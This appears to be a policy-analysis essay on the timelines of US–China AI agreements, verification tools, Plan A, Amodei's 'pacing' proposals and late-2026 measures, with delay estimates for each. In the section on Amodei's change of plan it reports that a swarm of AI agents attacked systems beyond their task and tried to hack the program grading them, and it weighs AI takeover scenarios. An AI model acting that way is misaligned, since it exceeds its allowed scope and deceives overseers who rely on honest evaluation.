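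Suppose the two governments began work on the agreement in January 2027. If they moved as fast as the governments that agreed to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, the agreement would be in force in six months, and the chips would be in monitored facilities by the end of October. At the pace of New START, the chips would be there in March 2029. Only the first date falls within a window of several months to two years. But the accident treaty required very little of its members, and MIRI's draft would require more than New START did, so the later date looks more realistic even for two willing governments.

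### Six stages without dates

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. An appendix describes six stages by which governments might build up to it. Scher and colleagues present these as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates. They also don't say how useful each stage would be without the others, but much of that follows from what the stage contains.

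| Stage | What governments do | What remains if they go no further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule out some uses of AI, including being first to use it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips | Less danger of a sudden crisis, but no limit on development |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and announce large training runs in advance | Earlier warning of what the other side is building |
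| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them | Tested methods that a later agreement could use |
| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force | A halt for as long as the agreement lasts |
| 5 | Use the time to work on alignment and on the social effects of AI | Knowledge that would survive the agreement's collapse |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely | An end to the acute risk period |

Binding limits on training begin only at stage four, just as the ozone treaties began with an agreement that limited no chemicals. If time ran out during stage three, the two countries would know a good deal about each other's AI but would have done little to stop it. The early stages are still worth starting because they would shorten the later ones and give officials a secure channel to use in a crisis.

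The draft's appendix also lists steps that governments could take immediately, including locating the world's AI chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and funding trial inspections that use satellite images. Most of these steps don't require a treaty, and a single government could take several of them on its own.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and says it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the American government makes wise choices, while everyone else behaves as the group would expect.

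In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their computing hardware, the world pauses all new training, and a long negotiation follows. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", meaning companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. They keep only the weights private, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a minor contributor to the plan, both countries then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. They stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment until about 2040.

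These dates already look late. When Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, discussed it with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so a deal in 2029 would have been roughly in time. By November, the group expected automated researchers in 2027, which would put a 2029 deal more than a year after the automation it was supposed to precede. The group says it would like something like Plan A soon, because it is unsure how much time remains, and nothing in the plan requires waiting until 2029. But a government that began in 2027 would have to do without much of the preparation.

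In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote Plan A, sorted possible plans by level of political will. Each level gives developers a different amount of time to spend on safety before somebody less careful overtakes them.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time to spend on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enough governments for a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which treats a longer American lead as a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
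| C | The leading company, which is ready to use up most of its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A few dozen people at most inside a leading company that is not very concerned | Almost none |

Leads in late 2026 are at or below the bottom of these ranges. The top American companies are roughly level, so a company that chose Plan C might have no lead to use up. Plan B needs a lead of at least a year, but the American lead over China is six to nine months, so the US government would have to slow China down as well as restrain its own companies. An agreement is the only one of the four plans that doesn't depend on somebody being far ahead. That is a good reason to want one, but it doesn't show that an agreement can be ready in time.

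### Pausing before negotiating

In the story, the pause begins with the deal, but by December 2026 the group wanted the pause to come first. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, the United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China. This fallback is the group's own Plan B.

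Pausing first is faster because it needs one government instead of two. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic shows how quickly officials can act, though a court could end a long pause early. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate at home and then invite China to match it.

It is less clear how long the United States could pause alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, because he thinks Chinese progress largely depends on copying American progress and would slow down too. Gan's model, which makes a similar assumption, gives about 12 months. Both estimates are shorter than the 22 months New START took. If an AI treaty took as long, China would have to join the pause well before it was ready, just as the Soviet Union and the United States both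 stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated.

The fallback also gets weaker as the talks go on. Under Plan B the United States would slow down only as far as its lead allowed, but a pause uses up the same lead. If talks collapsed after eight months, there might be no lead left. A deadline would help, for instance a pause that lapses after three months unless China has stopped large training runs too. But a short pause gives up less of the lead than an open-ended one, so it would be a weaker signal of American intentions.

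### How long verification takes to build

Neither country will trust the other to stop, so the timetable depends partly on how soon they can check. The best methods for checking aren't ready to use. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], December 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, also found that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

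Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification is meant to establish that a data centre only runs existing models (inference). One method is to repeat a random sample of the data centre's work and compare the results. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Training verification, which is probably harder, would confirm that a training run stays within agreed limits. Plan A puts inference-only verification first. Lui supports work on it but warns against relying on it almost entirely, since it could support a complete pause but not an agreement that allows some training.

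| Check | When it could start | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Now | Where large data centres are |
| Chip makers' sales records | As soon as governments demand them | Who bought the chips |
| Visits by inspectors | As soon as both sides allow them | Whether a site holds AI chips and whether they are switched off |
| Companies' own records of computing use | Soon, though the simplest version is easy to cheat | How much computing goes into making AI more capable |
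| Inference-only verification | Perhaps one to two years | Whether chips run only approved models |
| Training verification | Probably later | Whether training stays within a limit |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports the upper half of this table. It lists the amount of computing power, its location and its split between training and inference among the things states can verify now or soon. Dean and Larsen work out the fourth check in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every job on its chips so that outsiders could see what share of its computing power goes into improving AI. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but think extra safeguards would limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

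A pause need not wait for new verification tools. David (in Somerville) points out that countries could stop training today by shutting data centres down and sending inspectors, and that the new tools would allow the data centres to reopen. An idle data centre is much easier to check than a running one. The one or two years needed to develop the tools matter mostly because, until they are ready, a verified pause would also cut off AI for the customers those data centres serve, and few governments would put up with that for long.

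Money spent now could bring the date forward. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion. IFP, an American think tank, wants a government agency and the industry to lead a consortium that would build and test prototypes. Neither step requires China's consent, and both would still be useful if negotiations began late.

### Whether drafting and AI could speed up the talks

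MIRI's text cites arms control precedents for its articles and could give officials a starting point, as the 1962 draft did for the test ban negotiators. Officials would still have to find out what the other side will accept, which was the harder part of both the test ban and the Baruch Plan.

AI might compare drafts of an agreement overnight, work out how a proposed limit would affect each country, or search sales records for missing chips. But William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that human decisions may not speed up along with technology. They considered a scenario in which AI fits a century of technical progress into a decade. At ten times the normal pace, leaders facing something like the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have about 31 hours.

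Kokotajlo partly agrees. When Rodriguez asked whether people could keep up, he answered that social progress "is limited by the humans who are only thinking at 1x speed", though he expects advice from much faster AIs to push the real pace above that. In *AI 2040*, however, those advisers flourish in the 2030s, after the deal. An AI good enough to transform diplomacy before a deal might be close to the kind the deal is supposed to prevent. Each government would also have reason to distrust the other's AI, and perhaps its own.

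Kokotajlo's other idea about speed seems more useful. He compares Plan A with cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Their staffs stayed in constant contact and settled practical questions one at a time, rather than all at once in a treaty, while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the bomb project. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials could begin in this way with whatever checks already exist, and add rules as they agreed on them. The result would be less binding than a treaty, as the nuclear cuts of 1991 were, but its first parts could take effect within weeks.

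### Whether the two governments would want it

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to hold China back to encourage a mutual deal. The AI Futures Project expects China to be easier to persuade. It reasons that Chinese leaders share Americans' fears of disruption and loss of control, and that an enforced tie would suit them because they are losing the race. Plan A allows other countries to catch up, which answers part of Salib's objection.

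But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with pausing first. If China would sign a treaty because it is behind, each month of an American pause gives it less reason to sign. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. Supporters of pausing first would have to argue that Chinese leaders would also fear the technology itself, and that an American pause would show them the fear was genuine. They may be right. By September 2026, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the American and Chinese leaders, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though putting AI on an agenda is far short of agreeing to halt it.

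Plan A pays less attention to the American side because its story assumes a wise president. It expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would have the most power to lose, but doesn't explain how to overcome it. The Center for American Progress argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust, but that important groups may not engage until at least one of the two governments treats slowing AI as a priority. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Much of the remaining 80% or more seems to reflect doubt about whether governments will choose a deal, and five extra years might not remove that doubt.

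### Secret projects

Under either plan, a country could sign and then cheat. The AI Futures Project believes that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the high power use of data centres. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

That calculation depends on how quickly methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that continued, the hidden 1.5% of chips could after about four years do training that would need all of today's chips. A cheat would not necessarily win then, since the legal projects would have advanced too. But four years is much less than ten, so slowing the research itself matters a great deal.

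The two groups disagree about how to do that. MIRI's researchers would ban the research, while the AI Futures Project would make companies publish it so that everyone can see dangerous work and agree to stop it. A commenter on the announcement of the group's Plan A objected that the field has always advanced through open publication, and that somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict who may learn about advanced AI, as governments do with nuclear weapons. The group replied that Plan A already includes serious efforts to slow such progress. It was open to stricter rules if there were political will, but feared that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

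Another commenter pointed out that under the stricter scheme, with American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method discovered there, and each could run it in secret. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, and valued the restrictions mainly for the time they would gain before such a discovery.

### When an agreement ends

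Astral Codex Ten cites nuclear arms treaties as a warning. START I and New START together lasted about three decades before expiring in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years. In Gan's model, a pause between rivals could stop being worthwhile after about 19 months if their computing power keeps growing.

An AI agreement that collapsed could leave the world worse off than before. Kokotajlo warns that countries might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. The leader would also have less room for caution if its rival had caught up. To prevent this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New Chinese data centres would be in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its own machines to stop the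 other from taking them, and the race would resume from roughly where it had stopped.

The plan is ingenious, but nobody has tried it, and it would take years to build. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that adding data centres during the deal makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat, verification works and the destruction is reliable. If any of these is false, building fewer would be safer.

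Scher and colleagues try to make leaving their proposed agreement difficult. A country must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year. After it leaves, the remaining members could still attack any project aimed at superintelligence. They acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. For governments that want stronger methods, they suggest options such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

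The risk of collapse is also the main reason the AI Futures Project prefers a slowdown to a long halt. It thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly fall apart within a decade or so, and wants researchers to have made as much progress on alignment as possible by then. MIRI's researchers reply that nobody knows how much capability is safe, so using stronger AI to help with alignment is a gamble. But they think a pause of only five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race. If they are right, an agreement could be worth making even if it later failed, as long as it began before anyone had built the AI it was meant to prevent.

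## The campaign to slow AI development, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people who wanted to slow AI began building the kind of coalition a pivotal process needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave them a plan in an essay on the weekend of 12 September. By the end of that month, rival companies, the White House and the Chinese government had all agreed to something. Measures that actually slow AI took longer to appear, and by 6 December the clearest examples were all at Anthropic.

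### Amodei's change of plan

Amodei had already complained about slow institutions in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

The law he proposed in June resembled American aviation safety rules. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but the proposal did not limit the pace of development. Before June he had supported only transparency rules, because he thought nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew enough to write good safety requirements. He accepted that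 governments might have to go further "perhaps relatively soon", but advised them not to act before the evidence justified it.

By September Amodei wanted such a limit, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

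Even if Congress had passed his June proposal within three months, which would have been extraordinarily fast, the law would have lacked the measure he by then considered most urgent.

The September plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
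- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei called this "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He had not seen much point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

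### The first seventeen days

Employees had made a similar request before Amodei did. In late July, according to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 staff at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. This was a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, and easier to sign.

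Rival chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay within days. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, but noted that other pressures still favoured speed. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were more mixed.

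The political scientist Dave Karpf objected to who was leading the campaign. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed that a race for customers and investors was the worst way to develop AI. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

Coordination between companies also carried a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. The suit may well fail, but meanwhile it gives companies a reason to prefer steps they can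 take alone.

The White House responded on 29 September, 17 days after the essay. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results.

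The accord created no legal duties, although it left open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Like Amodei's first step, the accord relies on outside evaluators, but none of its four layers limits the pace of development.

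### Washington, Beijing and London

The American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the Washington meeting, on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

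China confirmed both agreements the next day. The White House had said the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it AI.

As of 10 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

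The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

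MIRI's researchers sketched six stages for building up to a halt. The incident channel and the military understanding resemble parts of the first two, and limits on training begin only at the fourth. The two governments agreed to the channel less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, which suggests that something other than slow procedure keeps them from the later stages. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may be choosing easy subjects such as farm trade first to build trust. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

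Britain proposed a broader but slower approach. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. His office said that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. G20 leaders usually hold their summit towards the end of the year, so a compact signed there might come after the automated AI researchers that forecasters expect in 2027.

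### What was in operation by 6 December

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced several measures at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused some model launches.

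As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

The table separates statements, which bind nobody, from commitments to do something and from measures that people are already carrying out.

| Date | Step | Status by 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Employees ask for tools to control the pace of AI | Statement |
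| 12 September | Amodei proposes his three steps, and Altman and Musk welcome them | Statement |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises access for embedded evaluators | In operation |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Commitment |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Commitment without legal force |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions | Commitment, by Bessent's account |
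| 30 November | Anthropic reports a pretraining delay and paused launches | In operation |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period | Commitment, for each new frontier model |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a US law | Statement |
| 30 November | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact | Statement |

The pretraining delay is the only measure in operation that directly slows the development of a more capable model. Embedded evaluators can find out what a company is doing, and a paused launch keeps a model from the public, but researchers can keep working in both cases. A single company can act within weeks because it needs nobody else's consent, but acting alone leaves its rivals free to continue.

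### How much time Anthropic's measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day later, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland was describing how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks and can use what they learn when pretraining starts, which makes up for most of the apparent delay.

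A waiting period works differently, because companies normally use each new model straight away to build the next one. If they have to wait 14 days, their researchers must keep using the previous model for two more weeks each time. Lifland's estimates use the two milestones from the group's forecasts: the Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research, and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can also do nearly all other white-collar work.

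| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | About 2 weeks for the first milestone and 4 weeks for the second |
| A 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second |
| Limiting research on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

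The second milestone moves further than the first, probably because AI does more and more of the research as the first approaches, so using an older model slows the work more. The last row is Dean and Larsen's rough estimate for a cap on computing power. It is far larger than the others because the cap restricts the research itself, whatever model the researchers use. "Intelligence explosion" is their term for the period when AI improves itself very rapidly.

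The group gets these numbers by simulating AI progress with and without each measure and comparing the dates on which the milestones arrive. The results are medians from wide distributions, so a delay could easily be much shorter or longer. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. But the estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only models that advance the frontier. The group had also decided in November that its model was predicting too little acceleration, so the medians may change.

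Even on the generous assumptions, these gains are small compared with the time institutions need. The 1986 treaty on reporting nuclear accidents took six months, the EU's amendment to its AI Act took eight, and New START took 22. A 14-day waiting period would add about a twelfth of the time the fastest of these took. Only the cap on computing power would give diplomats enough time to start and finish a quick treaty. Dean and Larsen recommend using the year to negotiate a treaty, because they think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over.

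*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining a cap on AI R&D compute with a waiting period before deployment. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would have longer-lasting effects. If one were much easier to get adopted, advocates should push for that one.

### Turning a waiting period into law

The 60 to 90-day waiting period is part of the law that Amodei outlined in November. He wants legislation on five principles:

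- companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models;
- embedded evaluators get employee-like access at every frontier company;
- a waiting period limits recursive self-improvement, and a qualified agency can lengthen it;
- the government can hold back training or use of models whose capabilities have outrun their safety and security.

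He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports both. A federal law that blocked state laws would also slow regulation, because all of it would then depend on a single slow process.

The estimate of a two-month delay assumes that the waiting period is in force in January 2027, but the next Congress only convenes that month. If Congress moved as fast as the EU did with its amendment, the law would take effect in September 2027, at the end of the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei expected a swarm of agents to become capable of taking over the internet. An agency might then need another 13 months to write detailed rules, based on the Cato Institute's median for major regulations. Congress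 could avoid that second delay by writing an initial waiting period of 60 or 90 days into the law itself.

An earlier bill shows that drafting is only part of the problem. In June, Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats planned to strongly oppose a bill known as GAAIA because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too. The Democrats' reason no longer applied after November, when they won control of Congress. But the president is reluctant to add guardrails and can still veto a bill, and somebody still has to turn Amodei's principles, which are an early outline, into legal text.

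Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it is a serious problem that nobody has settled what "pacing" means. Opponents can attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters can promise benefits that no real rule would deliver. Leicht expects the government to try to slow AI at some point anyway, probably after further accidents or alarm about self-improvement, and to use bad methods if nobody has worked out good ones by then.

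Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research requires outsiders to know how companies use their chips. During a waiting period, for example, a company could secretly run its newest model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland therefore wants companies to start by publishing audited figures on their chip use. They could do this without a law, which would remove one cause of delay if a law came later.

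### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that last belief.

The AI Futures Project would rather pause first and then negotiate with China, and much of its disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and he wrote in November that the right choices could make it "very small". Lifland replies that researchers are not a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help.

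Nobody has enough evidence to settle that question. If Amodei is right and governments pause anyway, people wait longer for cures and some die as a result. But if Lifland is right and companies only pace themselves, the harm could be permanent. That difference favours the longer delay, provided that China or another rival does not use the pause to build the same dangerous AI first.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that Americans worry too much about this. Parrack estimates the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, above Dan Wang's estimate of seven to one, and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more work, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do. The United States could therefore slow down and later speed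 up again. Parrack recognises that the argument would weaken if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not.

Others doubt that the United States should slow down. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. On the day he hosted the accord's signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Leicht accepts pacing but calls a full pause a blunder, because the country might have to resume from a worse position.

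Some measures may also help without delaying capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research without cutting its capability research. In the model, doing this mostly at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and postpones no milestones. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research does at most one percentage point better for the same loss of service to customers.

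A company could do this without falling behind its rivals in research or waiting for a treaty. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still appalling, and the improvement depends on Gan's assumption that extra computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge, which pessimists about alignment doubt.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

The embedded evaluators are the best evidence that small steps can lead to larger ones. Anthropic alone promised them on 12 September. Seventeen days later, six companies accepted the weaker principle of independent checks on their safety controls. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with its evaluators and Amodei was proposing to make them compulsory for everyone. If Congress takes up the idea, it can ask people who have done the job how much access they needed.

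Lifland likewise values the 14-day waiting period partly as practice. Anthropic will find out whether its researchers can do without their newest model for two weeks, and how to tell which models the wait applies to. Regulators could use those answers to write a rule with a longer wait.

Amodei also expects competition to spread good practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this approach but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. To lead by example, Anthropic also has to stay near the front of AI development. That encourages other companies to race, and they may copy its speed more readily than its caution.

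The accord shows how a small step might instead replace a larger one. Amodei called it "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. An official who shares Sacks's view has less reason to support a law than before the companies signed. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 similarly reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

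A little false comfort would be enough to cancel the benefit of measures this small. If Anthropic's waiting period delayed full automation of AI research by two weeks but led Congress to postpone a stronger law until after its summer recess, the country would have less time to prepare than if Anthropic had done nothing.
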